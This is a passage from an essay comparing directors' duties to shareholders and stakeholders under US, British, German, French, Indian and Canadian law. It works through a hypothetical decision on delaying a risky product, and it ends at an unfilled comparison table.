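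Most of these statutes use the word "may", so a board that ignores its workers does not violate them. Pennsylvania's statute goes further than most because under it directors need not treat any group's interests, including the shareholders', as dominant. But only the company, or a shareholder suing on its behalf, can enforce the directors' duty in Pennsylvania. New York's statute states that it creates no duties to the groups it lists.

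The statutes therefore change what directors can safely admit. In our example, a Pennsylvania board could record that it was delaying the product's release to protect strangers, and a shareholder who sued would find it hard to argue that this aim was improper. If the board released the product instead, the strangers could not use the statute against it.

### Who can still take directors to court

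In 2025 Delaware and Texas both made it harder for shareholders to sue. Delaware's changes mainly concern deals between a company and a shareholder who controls it. Such a shareholder could use that control to get a good price at the other shareholders' expense, so judges review these deals under a test called entire fairness. The defendants must prove that both the price and the process were fair. That usually takes a lot of evidence, so these suits are hard to dismiss early and expensive to defend.

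Under a 2024 ruling, a controlling shareholder's deal qualified for the milder business judgment rule only if it won approval from both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders' votes. Senate Bill 21, which Delaware enacted in March 2025, makes either approval enough, unless the controller is buying out the other shareholders. It narrows the definition of a controller, so that someone with less than half of the votes generally qualifies only with at least a third of them and managerial power over the company. The bill also tightens the limits on which company records shareholders may inspect.

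In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected a shareholder's argument that the new law was unconstitutional. He held shares in Clearway Energy, which had bought a wind power asset from its majority owner for $117m. The judges reasoned that the Court of Chancery could still hear claims like his and that legislators could change the standard it applied. Legislators had made a similar change after a 1985 ruling against careless directors, when they let companies exempt directors from damages. The judges also allowed the law to cover past deals, except where someone had sued by 17 February 2025.

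Competition between states helps explain the change. Potter Anderson, which represented Delaware in the case, says that legislators acted amid concerns that companies would move elsewhere and take their franchise fees with them. *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, mentions that lawyers call this "DExit". Texas is trying to attract these companies. According to the sponsor's statement in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the state's Senate Bill 29 aims to make Texas "the corporate law capital of America".

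That bill, which became law on 14 May 2025 (Pillsbury, 2025), writes the business judgment rule into statute. It also lets public companies incorporated in Texas bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a set stake of up to 3% (Dykema, *Corporate Law Overhaul*, 2025). Smaller shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the threshold (Mondaq, *Texas Corporations Gain New Governance Tools and Increased Predictability in Shareholder Disputes*). Shareholders of listed companies can no longer demand records in connection with a derivative suit (Association of Corporate Counsel, *Texas Mean Business*, 2025). A district court has upheld the ownership threshold (*Derivative Suits*, March 2026).

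If the company in our example were worth $50bn, a shareholder might need to own $1.5bn of its shares to sue on its behalf under Texas law, while one share could be enough under Delaware law. Both states reduced shareholders' power, but neither gave any of that power to employees, customers or the public. Facing fewer suits gives a board more freedom to release a dangerous product as well as to delay it.

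### Recording the reasons for a delay

Suppose the company in our example is an ordinary Delaware corporation and its board votes to delay. The engineers' estimate makes delay look $1.5bn worse for shareholders than release. But that comparison covers only the cost of the delay and the compensation after a disaster, and directors may think it leaves out other risks, such as a leak of the estimate. If they saw a 10% chance that an early release would lead to a leak that cost the company $15bn in sales, the expected loss would be $1.5bn, enough to cancel the difference. Any further advantage of delay would then make it the better choice for shareholders.

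| Reason in the board's minutes | Position in Delaware |
|---|---|
| The product is new, and the true risk may be above 4% | Safe |
| Customers and regulators will trust the company more, which will be worth more than the delay costs | Safe |
| The delay will cost shareholders money, but the harm to strangers matters more | Invites a suit |
| Shareholders own other companies that a disaster would damage | Invites a suit, unless the board also explains how delay helps this company |

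Business reasons protect directors legally only if the directors believe them. Good faith depends on what directors were trying to do, so a board that delayed to protect strangers and then made up a story about customer trust would be taking a risk, especially if its emails came out in court. Directors who care about the public should look for business reasons before they vote. They will often find some, because being known for a disaster is usually bad for a company.

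Even a board that gave public safety as its only reason might win in court. Ford was withholding cash from minority shareholders, the Craigslist directors were cutting back a minority shareholder's rights, and Revlon's board was selling the company. A judge might well be more lenient than in those cases with independent directors who gave up $2bn to prevent a catastrophe and gained nothing themselves. But their lawyers could not promise that, and the exemption from damages might not apply.

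The board would have much less discretion if it had put the company up for sale. Suppose one buyer offers $60bn in cash and intends to release the product at once, while another offers $59bn and promises to make it safe first. Under *Revlon*, directors who took the lower bid to protect the public would breach their duty of loyalty.

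## The case for answering to stakeholders

Delaware directors who delay a profitable product to protect people outside the company should be ready to explain how the delay helps the company. Dodd (1932), in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?*, thought directors should be free to delay it for those people's sake.

### Dodd and Berle

Dodd was answering Adolf Berle's view that directors are trustees for shareholders alone. He agreed that the law should stop managers from diverting shareholders' money to themselves, but he thought the law encourages business mainly because business serves the community, and that the owners' profit is secondary. American railways already had to charge reasonable rates, treat customers alike and get a public board's consent before issuing new shares. Dodd expected public opinion to demand more of other companies too, especially job security for their workers.

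Berle could have accepted all these rules and still held that directors should seek profit within them. Dodd replied that someone who owns his own business may treat his workers better than the law requires, because he shares the moral standards of his time. Shareholders who have never seen the factory are unlikely to do so. If directors may serve only those shareholders, nobody in the company can lawfully act on its social responsibilities until legislators compel it to. Dodd quoted Owen Young, an executive at General Electric, who saw himself as the trustee of an institution rather than as the investors' attorney. Young thought he had obligations to about fifty thousand shareholders, nearly a hundred thousand workers, the customers and the general public.

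Berle (1932) accepted this as economics and social theory but thought companies did not work that way in practice. He argued that the people who controlled large companies did not feel responsible to the community, and nobody could make them act as if they did. If the law relaxed their duty to shareholders, they would answer to no one and would probably take the money for themselves. Berle wanted to keep the duty until someone could offer "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". He also saw shareholders as ordinary savers, estimating that at least half the population relied on company securities, directly or through relatives, life insurance and savings banks.

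Dodd had already conceded that managers had a selfish reason to call themselves guardians of everyone's interests, because if they were merely the investors' agents, somebody else would get the job of protecting workers. He also admitted that serving groups with conflicting interests might be an impossible task that gave managers dangerous powers. His main claim was that the law did not forbid managers from trying to serve these groups.

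Lawyers still dispute whether the law has always required business corporations to serve their shareholders. *Changing Corporate Purpose* (2026), an article in the Southwestern Law Review, argues that it has, at least for modern business corporations. Before the Civil War, states chartered only companies that promised some public benefit, such as building a turnpike, but a fair number promised nothing more specific than economic growth.

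People give at least three reasons why companies should serve stakeholders: it is profitable, it is right, and a board should mediate impartially among everyone who has invested in the company. These reasons can lead to different decisions in our example.

### Because it pays

The instrumental claim is that directors should look after stakeholders because this makes shareholders richer in the long run. Dodd thought it was largely true, since workers who feel secure spend more. Its premises are that the directors' job is to make money for shareholders and that treating people badly usually costs a company more than it saves. Whether the second is true depends on the company. A restaurant that poisons its customers soon loses them, but a factory may pollute a river for decades if the people downstream don't buy its products.

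General Motors tells its directors that addressing the concerns of customers, employees and suppliers will advance shareholders' long-term interests. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, consider this no different in practice from shareholder primacy, because a sensible board that cared only about shareholders would do the same. Jensen, who objected to making managers answer to several groups, approved of this approach. It changes what directors pay attention to, but they still answer only to shareholders.

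### Because it is right

Dodd thought social responsibility involved more than long-run profit. Managers of large companies have great power over other people's lives, and he believed the best of them come to feel responsible for how they use it. Edward Freeman, an American business ethicist whose 1984 book *Strategic Management* did much to popularize the word "stakeholder", later argued that companies must not treat people merely as a means to someone else's profit.

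This claim needs more premises than the instrumental one:

- A loss to a worker or a neighbour matters for its own sake, as a loss to an investor does.
- Contracts and regulation do not prevent all such losses.
- Directors can prevent some of them, because they often learn of a danger before regulators do.
- Directors will do so if the law lets them.

Hansmann and Kraakman, who defend shareholder primacy, accept the first premise and part of the second. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to trust directors.

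### The board as referee

*A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (Blair and Stout, 1999) starts from the fact that shareholders are not the only people who invest in a company. Suppose an engineer spends two years learning to run a machine that only one company uses. She is then worth $150,000 a year there but $100,000 anywhere else. The company could cut her pay to $101,000 and she would still stay. If she expects that, she won't spend the two years. Investors are also vulnerable, because once the company has spent their money on the machine, they cannot easily get it back.

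A team will struggle to write a contract dividing its profit when nobody can tell who produced what. If the members fix their shares in advance, each will be tempted to let the others do the work. If they divide the profit afterwards, they will waste time and money fighting over it. Blair and Stout suggest that people form public corporations, whose shares trade on a market, to solve this problem. Everyone gives up control to a board, which settles disputes about who does what and who gets what. Blair and Stout recall an account of Chinese labourers who pulled boats upriver in teams and hired someone to whip any of them who slacked.

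In Blair and Stout's theory, directors are trustees for the company, and no member of the corporate team, including shareholders and employees, commands them. Shareholders elect the board, but Blair and Stout think these votes may do little more than offset managers' influence over it. Some reformers want employees to be able to elect or sue directors, but Blair and Stout would keep directors independent of both employees and shareholders. Directors who want to keep their jobs must still give every essential group enough to make it stay.

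Blair and Stout acknowledge that this arrangement has drawbacks and limits. Their theory does not fit a company whose founder controls the board. Team members can count on only a little more than they could earn elsewhere, which may be less than a fair share, and powerful groups may get far more. Directors with little of their own money at stake may also be careless. Blair and Stout reply that a board could waste half of what the team gains by working together and the team's members might still be better off than without the board. Bratton (2021), in *Team Production Revisited*, judged the theory favourably two decades later.

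### Letting each company choose a purpose

The British economist Colin Mayer wants companies to choose their own purpose, within limits. According to Hopt, Mayer thinks companies exist to solve the problems of people and the planet, and that profits should come from doing so. He argued that the law should make every company write a purpose into its articles (its founding rules) and give directors a duty to pursue it. He later qualified this after criticism from the scholar Paul Davies. Mayer also wants profit to be calculated differently, because he objects to companies making money by leaving others to bear the costs.

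A specific corporate purpose would meet Jensen's demand for a single goal. But many companies' purposes are vague. Google's is to organize the world's information and make it accessible, and Adidas hopes to change lives through sport. Neither purpose would help a board choose between a delay that costs $2bn and a 1% chance of disaster.

### Comparing one group's losses with another's

Critics of stakeholderism point out that directors have no common measure for weighing, say, jobs in Ohio against a cleaner river in Texas. Directors can therefore choose the weights that suit them, as Jensen objected, and answer to no one, as Berle feared.

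One reply is that courts and regulators already judge people who must serve several interests. A trustee may hold money for a widow, who wants income now, and for her children, who want the capital to grow. Judges expect the trustee to be fair to both and can decide whether he was. The railways Dodd discussed had to satisfy regulators as well as investors. Hopt notes that bank regulators now see the main aim of bank governance as protecting stakeholders in line with the public interest.

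Another reply is that exact weights often do not matter. In our example, a director will vote for delay whether they give strangers' losses half the weight of shareholders' losses or equal weight, because both are above the threshold of one third. Shareholder value is also less precise than it sounds. Directors have to guess what will raise it in ten years' time, and judges who apply the business judgment rule do not check their guesses.

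These replies show that somebody could judge whether a board had treated everyone fairly. But the widow can take her trustee to court and a regulator can punish a bank, whereas most constituency statutes give employees and neighbours no similar power. Hopt thinks enforcement is the main problem for legislators who want to promote stakeholders' interests.

Bebchuk and Tallarita add that asking directors to look after stakeholders could do harm. Directors might use it as an excuse to resist shareholders, and legislators might put off regulation that would work better. As an example of the excuse, they cite the president of the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, who argued that concern for stakeholders was a reason to oppose activist hedge funds. These funds buy shares to press for changes.

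### What 181 chief executives promised

In 1997 the Business Roundtable declared that directors' "paramount duty" was to shareholders (Los Angeles Times, *Big Business puts the shareholder value myth in the grave*, 2019). In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a new Roundtable statement committing them to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

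Bebchuk and Tallarita studied the 128 listed American companies among the signatories. They reasoned that if a company intended to follow the statement its chief executive had signed, it would change its instructions to directors, so they collected more than 600 corporate documents and looked at the two years after the signing.

| What they checked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Governance guidelines, which set out the board's aims | 105 companies updated them. Nine changed the wording on the company's purpose, and 57 kept shareholder primacy |
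| Shareholder proposals about carrying out the promise | 26 companies received them, and all 26 opposed them |
| Bylaws, the company's binding internal rules | Only one company's made any relevant mention of stakeholders |
| Directors' pay | No company tied it to how stakeholders fared |

Apple updated its corporate governance guidelines on the first anniversary of the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement and kept a sentence about serving shareholders' long-term interests. Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that the statement was mostly for show.

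However, their evidence is about documents, and directors may behave better than their guidelines require. The Business Roundtable has said that the best chief executives were already running their companies for all stakeholders. If so, signing its statement would have changed little. Most of the signatories' companies were also incorporated in Delaware, where promising to treat others as equal to shareholders could have caused legal trouble.

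Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, studied companies' conduct using Refinitiv's ratings of how they treat workers, communities and the environment. Companies whose chief executives signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement of commitment to stakeholders already scored better than other public companies, and in the following years their scores on employees and communities improved further. They were also slightly more likely to stop doing business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Dammann and Lawrence argue that signing gives investors information, because an executive who signs and then mistreats people risks public shame. Executives who don't intend to keep the promise face more of that risk, so they have more reason not to sign.

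Both studies can be right. Executives who already cared about stakeholders may have been more likely to sign, even if signing did not make them care more. Dammann and Lawrence also agree with the critics that the statement did not reject shareholder primacy. They read it as saying that companies have a moral duty to stakeholders and that looking after them is essential to shareholders' long-term wealth. Executives who believe this might favour workers when two plans look equally profitable, which is a much weaker commitment than giving up $1.5bn of expected value to protect strangers.

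### What directors bargained for

Constituency statutes allow a better test of directors' generosity, because directors in states that have them can openly favour stakeholders. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examined 110 sales of public companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019, each worth at least $50m. The companies were incorporated in 17 states with constituency statutes. Employees had good reason to want protection, because private equity firms give managers strong incentives to maximize financial returns, often at employees' expense.

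The sellers had time to bargain. In the median deal, almost six months passed between the first contact and the agreement, and in 78% of deals the sellers obtained better terms than the buyer first offered. Shareholders received a median premium of 25% over the earlier share price. The median company's executives received $13m for their shares and another $8m in payments connected with their jobs.

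In 95% of the deals, directors and executives negotiated no limits on the buyer's freedom to fire employees, according to a report on the study in Agenda (2020). Bebchuk and colleagues describe the few protections they found for stakeholders as generally cosmetic.

Critics could object that employees and suppliers often have contracts that compensate them if the new owner dismisses them. Bebchuk and colleagues answered in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) that legislators passed the statutes because they thought such contracts gave too little protection. Directors may also have been unsure what the statutes allowed, worried that shareholders would reject a lower price, or expected judges to follow *Revlon* and insist on the best price. Bebchuk and colleagues thought incentives were a more plausible explanation, because directors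 and executives gain from a higher price but gain little from protecting anyone else.

Their study covers only companies that were sold, so it would miss a board that protected its workers by turning a buyer away. Leaders may also care less about employees' goodwill when they are about to leave than when they have to run the company next year. The study is therefore strong evidence about sales of companies but weaker evidence about a board deciding when to release a product.

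### Whether to release the product

A board that looks after stakeholders because doing so is profitable will probably release the product in our example, as would a board that counted only shareholders' losses. It would change its mind only if an early release cost the company another $1.5bn even without a disaster, perhaps because its best engineers resigned in protest.

A board that cares about strangers for their own sake will delay if it gives their losses enough weight. The economist Alex Edmans would probably favour delay too. As Hopt describes his view, the value a company creates for society is like a pie, and directors should make the pie bigger rather than divide it differently. Delay makes the pie $3bn bigger on average, though the shareholders' slice is $1.5bn smaller.

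Blair and Stout's referee could well release the product. The team consists of people who have committed something to the company that they cannot easily take elsewhere, which most of the disaster's victims have not done. Suppose the company has 50,000 employees who would each lose $200,000 in specialized skills and benefits if it collapsed. Their total loss would be $10bn, which is an expected loss of $0.1bn at a 1% risk. Adding the shareholders' $0.5bn, the team would expect to lose $0.6bn from release and $2bn from delay. A town might count as a member of the team if it had built roads and schools for the company, but not just because it was nearby.

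In Mayer's view, the answer would depend on the purpose in the company's articles. If that purpose were to make this kind of product safe, the directors would have a duty to delay. If the company also had to subtract the expected harm to others from its profit, releasing the product would cost it $5bn on average, compared with $2bn for delaying.

None of this would matter much if the directors sold the company first. A Pennsylvania board, unlike a Delaware board, could lawfully accept $59bn from the buyer who would make the product safe instead of $60bn from the one who would release it at once. But if its members together owned 1% of the shares, they would receive $10m less.

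## Directors' duties in Britain, Germany, France, India and Canada

American constituency statutes let directors consider employees and neighbours but give those groups no way to enforce this. Britain and France go further by requiring boards to take employees, communities or the environment into account, and India requires directors to act in their interests. Germany and France give employees votes on the boards of large companies. These votes seem to have changed companies more than the directors' duties have, though less than either supporters or opponents expected.

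### Britain

Section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a director to do what he honestly thinks is most likely to make the company succeed for the benefit of its members, who in an ordinary company are its shareholders. He must also have regard to the long term, employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment, among other things. The Act's official notes call this "enlightened shareholder value", which is close to Jensen's view that managers should look after other groups to make the shares worth more. *Guidance on Directors' Duties* (2018), from GC100, an association of senior lawyers and company secretaries at large listed companies, similarly describes thinking about employees and customers as good business sense.

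The test is the director's own belief. A British board that delayed the product in our example would comply with section 172 if its members honestly thought that a reputation for care would be worth more than the $1.5bn that delay costs shareholders on average. A board that never discussed the people at risk would probably breach the section, even if releasing the product was best for shareholders.

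The people at risk could not sue over that breach. Directors owe their duties to the company, so the company has the claim, as Southgate explains in *Company law and corporate governance*. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf, but only with a judge's permission. In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental charity that owned 27 shares in the oil company Shell, sought permission to sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy. The High Court refused because it thought weighing climate risk against a company's other concerns was a management decision that judges were badly placed to make.

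Large British companies must also publish an annual statement on how their directors had regard to the matters in section 172. Anyone can read it, but only shareholders can vote against the directors if they find it unconvincing.

### Creditors of a failing company

The British duty changes when a company is close to failure. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA and others* (2022). In May 2009 the company AWA paid a €135m dividend to its only shareholder, Sequana, which wiped out most of a debt that Sequana owed it. AWA could pay its bills at the time, but it had a pollution liability of unknown cost. It went into insolvent administration almost ten years later. BTI, which had acquired AWA's legal claims, sued the directors for the money.

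BTI lost in all three courts. The Supreme Court accepted that a company's interests sometimes include those of its creditors as a whole. Most of the judges said this starts when directors know, or ought to know, that the company is insolvent or nearly so, or that it will probably end up in an insolvent liquidation or administration. Directors must then balance creditors against shareholders, giving creditors more weight as the company's troubles worsen. Once an insolvent liquidation is inevitable, creditors' interests come first, because the shares are worthless. A real risk of future insolvency is not enough, and AWA's directors had faced no more than that.

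By this test, the directors in our example do not have to protect the victims as creditors when they decide whether to release the product. It has a 1% chance of bankrupting the company, so bankruptcy is a real risk but far from probable, and nobody is yet a victim. After a disaster, the directors would have to look after the remaining $50bn. British directors must start considering creditors slightly earlier than Delaware directors, whose duties do not change while the company is solvent, but still far too late to affect the launch.

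### Germany's "interest of the enterprise"

German lawyers say that directors serve the interest of the enterprise, a phrase that came out of arguments about powerful shareholders. As late as 1904, according to Gelter, Germany's highest court described a corporation's purpose as "to work for shareholders". In 1917 the industrialist Walther Rathenau published a booklet complaining about shareholders who wanted quick gains. He argued that if Deutsche Bank's shareholders voted to close it down, the government could not let them, because large companies mattered too much to the country. The lawyer Fritz Haussmann criticized this as a theory of the *Unternehmen an sich*, the "enterprise in itself", but other lawyers liked the idea and kept his name for it.

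Inflation after the First World War made it easier to buy large blocks of shares, and companies especially feared foreign buyers. In 1927 the same court let the shipping company Hamburg-Süd issue shares with extra votes to a group that its own managers and supervisory board controlled, to keep out a bank. The judges reasoned that the company needed protection from its shareholders. Gelter thinks that reformers in Germany and France wanted to protect companies from large shareholders because such shareholders could quarrel, change sides or demand dividends at a bad time. The theory also suited managers, and some later German scholars thought its purpose was to justify managers' power.

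The Nazi government's company law of 1937 required managers to run a company for the good of the enterprise, its employees and the nation. It also stopped shareholders' meetings from giving managers orders, and one justice ministry official called the meeting a "dethroned king". In 1965 West Germany's parliament dropped the Nazi wording but kept managers independent. Section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act makes the management board responsible for running the company but does not specify a goal. The official report on the bill described it as self-evident that managers would take account of capital, employees and the public.

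German courts often refer to the interest of the enterprise but seldom define it or use it to choose between shareholders and anyone else. Gelter's main example is Mannesmann, which Vodafone bought after raising its offer from €240 a share to €360. Mannesmann's supervisory board then gave the chief executive a €16m bonus on top of his €15m severance payment. Prosecutors charged him and the board's members with a crime of disloyalty. The Federal Court of Justice overturned their acquittal because the bonus could not benefit a company that was about to be broken up, and the defendants later paid fines without admitting guilt. The judges mentioned creditors and the public, but they also said the payment would not have been a crime if all the shareholders had approved it. Gelter concludes that the court would have reached the same result under shareholder primacy.

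### Employees on German boards

The composition of German boards has had more effect. Employees choose a third or half of the supervisory board, which appoints the management board and can dismiss its members for cause. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, they choose half, but the chair, in practice always a shareholders' representative, has a second vote if there is a tie. In coal, iron and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees, shareholders have no casting vote. Lawyers call this system co-determination.

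German employees can also elect a works council in any workplace with at least five workers. The council helps decide working hours, leave and the use of monitoring technology. It can object to a dismissal, and the employer must then go to court to override the objection. About 40% of German workers have a works council, according to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026).

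Volkswagen has its own statute, which requires a two-thirds majority of the supervisory board to open or relocate a factory. Employees fill half of the seats, so they can block either decision. No clause about considering employees in the five countries' statutes gives them as much power.

### What employee seats do to wages and investment

Jensen and Meckling predicted in 1979 that workers with board seats would consume the company's assets, and that investors would then stop supplying capital. Supporters of co-determination hoped for higher wages and more productive companies. Both views are hard to test by comparing companies with and without employee directors, because the companies that have them are usually larger and differ in other ways too. *Economic Democracy at Work*, Scarpino's study of German companies in 2023 and 2024, found that workers received a larger share of the value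 their company added where they had board seats, but because it relied on such a comparison, it did not show that the seats were the cause.

Economists get better evidence from reforms that applied to some companies and not to very similar ones. In 1994 Germany stopped requiring stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees to give workers a third of the board seats, but kept the requirement for those formed before 10 August of that year. Jäger and Schoefer, with Jörg Heining, compared companies formed shortly before and after that date. They used limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect, to account for other differences between slightly older and slightly younger companies. A Finnish reform gave workers the right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees, and a French one required employee directors in companies with at least 1,000. The German and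 Finnish estimates come from *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021), and the French ones from *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025).

| Reform | Effect on wages | Effect on job security |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1994 | 1.0% higher (95% confidence interval: 1.9% lower to 3.9% higher) | No change in staff turnover |
| Finland, 1991 | 1.6% higher (0.2% lower to 3.4% higher) | Moves from a job into unemployment or out of work fell by 2 percentage points |
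| France, 2015 | No clear effect | The share of staff on fixed-term contracts fell by 1 to 2 percentage points in most estimates |

None of these studies found that employee seats reduced investment. *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (NBER, 2020) reports that the German companies that kept employee directors had 40 to 50% more capital in the long run. Jäger and Schoefer's more recent summary describes capital per worker as slightly higher, if anything. Either result counts against the 1979 prediction, at least for companies where workers have a third of the seats.

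German companies where employees hold half the board seats are harder to study, and estimates of how the extra seats affect company value differ widely. Gorton and Schmid (2004) found that these companies traded at a 31% discount to companies where employees held a third of the seats. Petry (2018), in *Mandatory Worker Representation on the Board and Its Effect on Shareholder Wealth*, studied how share prices moved on news of the 1976 law that introduced equal representation. Companies that were certain to be affected lost up to 1.5% on average, compared with other companies.

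The smaller figure is more believable. If crossing the threshold of 2,000 employees cost shareholders nearly a third of their money, many companies would stop at 1,999, but Jäger and colleagues report several studies that found no such bunching. Much of the 31% probably reflects other differences between the companies.

Equal representation seems to affect how companies invest. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Employee Board Representation and Capital Investment*, compared German companies on either side of the 2,000-employee threshold. Growing companies with equal representation responded more strongly to good investment opportunities. Shrinking ones were slower to cut investment, which suggests that employees resisted closing declining businesses. In riskier companies, the first effect was weaker and the second stronger.

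These effects are modest, partly because shareholders can nearly always outvote employees. In surveys that Jäger and colleagues collected, fewer than 5% of Finnish employee representatives thought they could affect strategic decisions, and Swedish managing directors described employee representatives as inactive when boards discussed strategy. Employee directors have more say over working conditions. Many European workers also had informal influence before they had board seats, and industry-wide agreements often set their wages.

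The effect of a written duty is hard to measure in the same way, because when a duty binds every company at once, there are no similar companies without it to compare. But judges have rarely relied on such a duty to protect employees or neighbours.

### France and Danone's mission

French lawyers had their own version of the enterprise in itself, the *intérêt social*, or interest of the company. They developed it from the 1930s, largely to restrain controlling shareholders. Its best-known use was in 1965, when the American majority owner of Fruehauf-France ordered it to cancel a sale of sixty trucks bound for China. French directors representing the minority shareholders asked a court to put a temporary administrator in charge. The court agreed because cancelling would have ruined the company and eliminated 650 jobs. Gelter reports that no similar ruling followed. Shareholders could also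 remove directors at any time by a simple majority, so a board that put the company's interest above theirs might soon have been replaced.

Few private French companies had employee directors when Gelter wrote in 2010. A 2013 law required the largest to appoint at least one, and in 2015 the threshold fell to 1,000 employees in France. Many French employers and unions had opposed the idea, but Mina and colleagues found no evidence that employee directors harmed companies' performance.

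France's PACTE law of 2019 added to the Civil Code a duty to manage every company in its own interest, considering the social and environmental issues its activity raises. Judges cannot annul a company's decision just because managers breached this duty. The law also lets a company call itself a *société à mission* if it writes a purpose and specific social and environmental objectives into its articles. The company must set up a mission committee, which includes an employee and reports to the shareholders each year, and have an independent body check its progress. If it falls short, a prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to order it to stop using the title, an unusual power for outsiders that does not extend to the board.

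In June 2020 Danone, the yogurt and bottled water company, became the first company on France's main share index to adopt the status, with more than 99% of the votes at its shareholders' meeting in favour. Its chairman and chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, was a well-known advocate of responsible business. Over the following months two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, complained that Danone had performed worse than rivals such as Nestlé and objected to Faber holding both jobs. The board removed him from both in March 2021.

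Danone kept its mission and its committee after Faber lost his job, so the case doesn't show that investors rejected the mission. He might have stayed if Danone's shares had done better. But the case does show that investors could put pressure on the board by threatening to replace the directors, who decided who ran the company. The mission committee had no vote on that decision.

### India

India's Companies Act 2013 has the strongest wording of the five. Section 166(2) requires a director to promote the company's objects for the benefit of its members as a whole, and to act in the best interests of the company, its employees, its shareholders and the community, and for the protection of the environment. It puts none of these groups first. In our example, outsiders' expected loss from releasing the product early is three times the shareholders' gain, so directors who took the section literally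 would find an early release hard to justify.

Few people can enforce the duties that section 166 of India's Companies Act places on directors. Shareholders elect directors and can remove them by a simple majority. Only shareholders and depositors (members of the public who have lent the company money) can bring class actions under the Act. A director who breaches section 166 can be fined up to 500,000 rupees (less than $6,000).

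The Indian Supreme Court did cite the section in 2021 when it ordered changes to power lines that were killing the great Indian bustard, an endangered bird. But conservationists had brought that case in the public interest to protect the bird, not to sue directors for running their companies badly. The section gives an Indian board strong legal cover for delaying the product, but creates little legal risk from the community if the board releases it.

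### Canada

The Supreme Court of Canada explained directors' duties in *BCE Inc. v. 1976 Debentureholders* (2008). Investors led by a teachers' pension fund had offered to buy BCE, a telecommunications company, for about 40% more than its previous share price. BCE's subsidiary Bell Canada would guarantee about C$30bn of the debt that paid for the deal. This made Bell Canada's existing bonds riskier, and their price fell by about 20%. Some bondholders sued.

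The bondholders lost. The court held that directors owe their duty to the corporation and that no group's interests automatically come first, though directors should be fair to everyone their decisions affect. The bondholders could reasonably expect the directors to consider their interests, and the directors had done so. They could have negotiated for more when they lent the money. The buyout collapsed later that year anyway, after accountants doubted that the company would be solvent with so much debt.

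The bondholders could sue under Canada's oppression remedy, which lets a judge step in when a company unfairly disregards the interests of its shareholders, creditors, directors or officers. Judges can also let other suitable people bring a claim. This right is broader than a derivative suit because claimants can win something for themselves. But the remedy does not protect neighbours' interests. People injured in a disaster might qualify as creditors, but by then the decision to release would be long past.

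Since 2019 Canada's federal company law has also stated that directors may consider employees, pensioners, consumers and the environment, much as American constituency statutes do. Canadian boards have more freedom than Delaware boards when selling a company, because the court in *BCE* did not adopt *Revlon*'s rule that directors must get shareholders the best price. A Canadian board, like a Pennsylvania one, could probably accept the lower bid from the buyer who promised to make the product safe.

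### The duty the EU dropped

In February 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would make large companies look for and try to prevent harm to people and the environment in their operations and supply chains. One article would have required directors, when acting in the company's best interest, to consider how their decisions would affect human rights, the climate and the environment. Several national governments thought this interfered with their own company law. The directive the EU adopted in 2024 contains no such duty.

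The EU has since narrowed the rest of the directive. An amendment of April 2025 delayed the first deadlines by a year, according to White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned*. A second amendment, in effect since 18 March 2026, limits the directive to EU companies with at least 5,000 employees and more than €1.5bn in turnover, and to foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. The 2024 thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450m. The second amendment also caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover and removes the requirement for climate plans, according to CSR in Deutschland's *Omnibus 1 directive comes into force*. EU countries have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029, according to DLA Piper's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*.

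For the people in our example, the most important loss is probably the EU-wide civil liability rule, which would have let victims claim compensation from companies that failed to do these checks. Whether victims can claim it now depends on each country's law. The directive might not have covered a dangerous product anyway, because it deals more with a company's operations and suppliers than with what happens when customers use its products.

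### When the people at risk are not employees

Board seats have done more for employees than statutory wording has done for anyone else. But most of the people at risk in our example are outside the company, and employee directors may not vote the way those people would like.

Suppose the company is German and has 50,000 employees. Its supervisory board, which has reserved the right to approve the launch, has ten members chosen by employees and ten by shareholders. The employees' expected loss from release is again $100m. If they bore more than 5% of the $2bn cost of delay, through smaller bonuses or lost jobs, they would lose more from delay than from release, and an employee director who thought only about the workforce would vote to release the product.

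The evidence from German companies with equal representation is mixed. Employee directors seem less keen than other directors on growth in risky businesses, which would favour delay. But they also resist shrinking a business, and they might see a delay that left a factory idle as shrinking it.

If all ten employee directors wanted to delay the release, they would need only one shareholders' representative to vote with them. Otherwise the board would split ten to ten, and the chair could use the second vote to release the product. Employee directors would see the engineers' estimate if the board received it, and they might have heard about it from the engineers, though they would have to keep the board's papers confidential.

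Volkswagen shows that giving some stakeholders board seats may not protect others. Employees hold half the seats on its supervisory board, and the state government of Lower Saxony, which holds a fifth of the shareholder votes, has seats too. In 2015 the company admitted that it had fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The pollution harmed people worldwide, while the employees and the state government had a strong interest in keeping Lower Saxony's factories busy.

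Board seats therefore help the people who hold them, and outsiders benefit only when their interests happen to be similar. Even so, a single director appointed to speak for the people at risk could ask for the engineers' estimate before the vote, which none of the five countries' written duties can do. That director would still need to persuade a majority.

The table applies the four tests to large companies in each country.

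| | Whose interests directors must serve | Who appoints and removes them | Who can sue them | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
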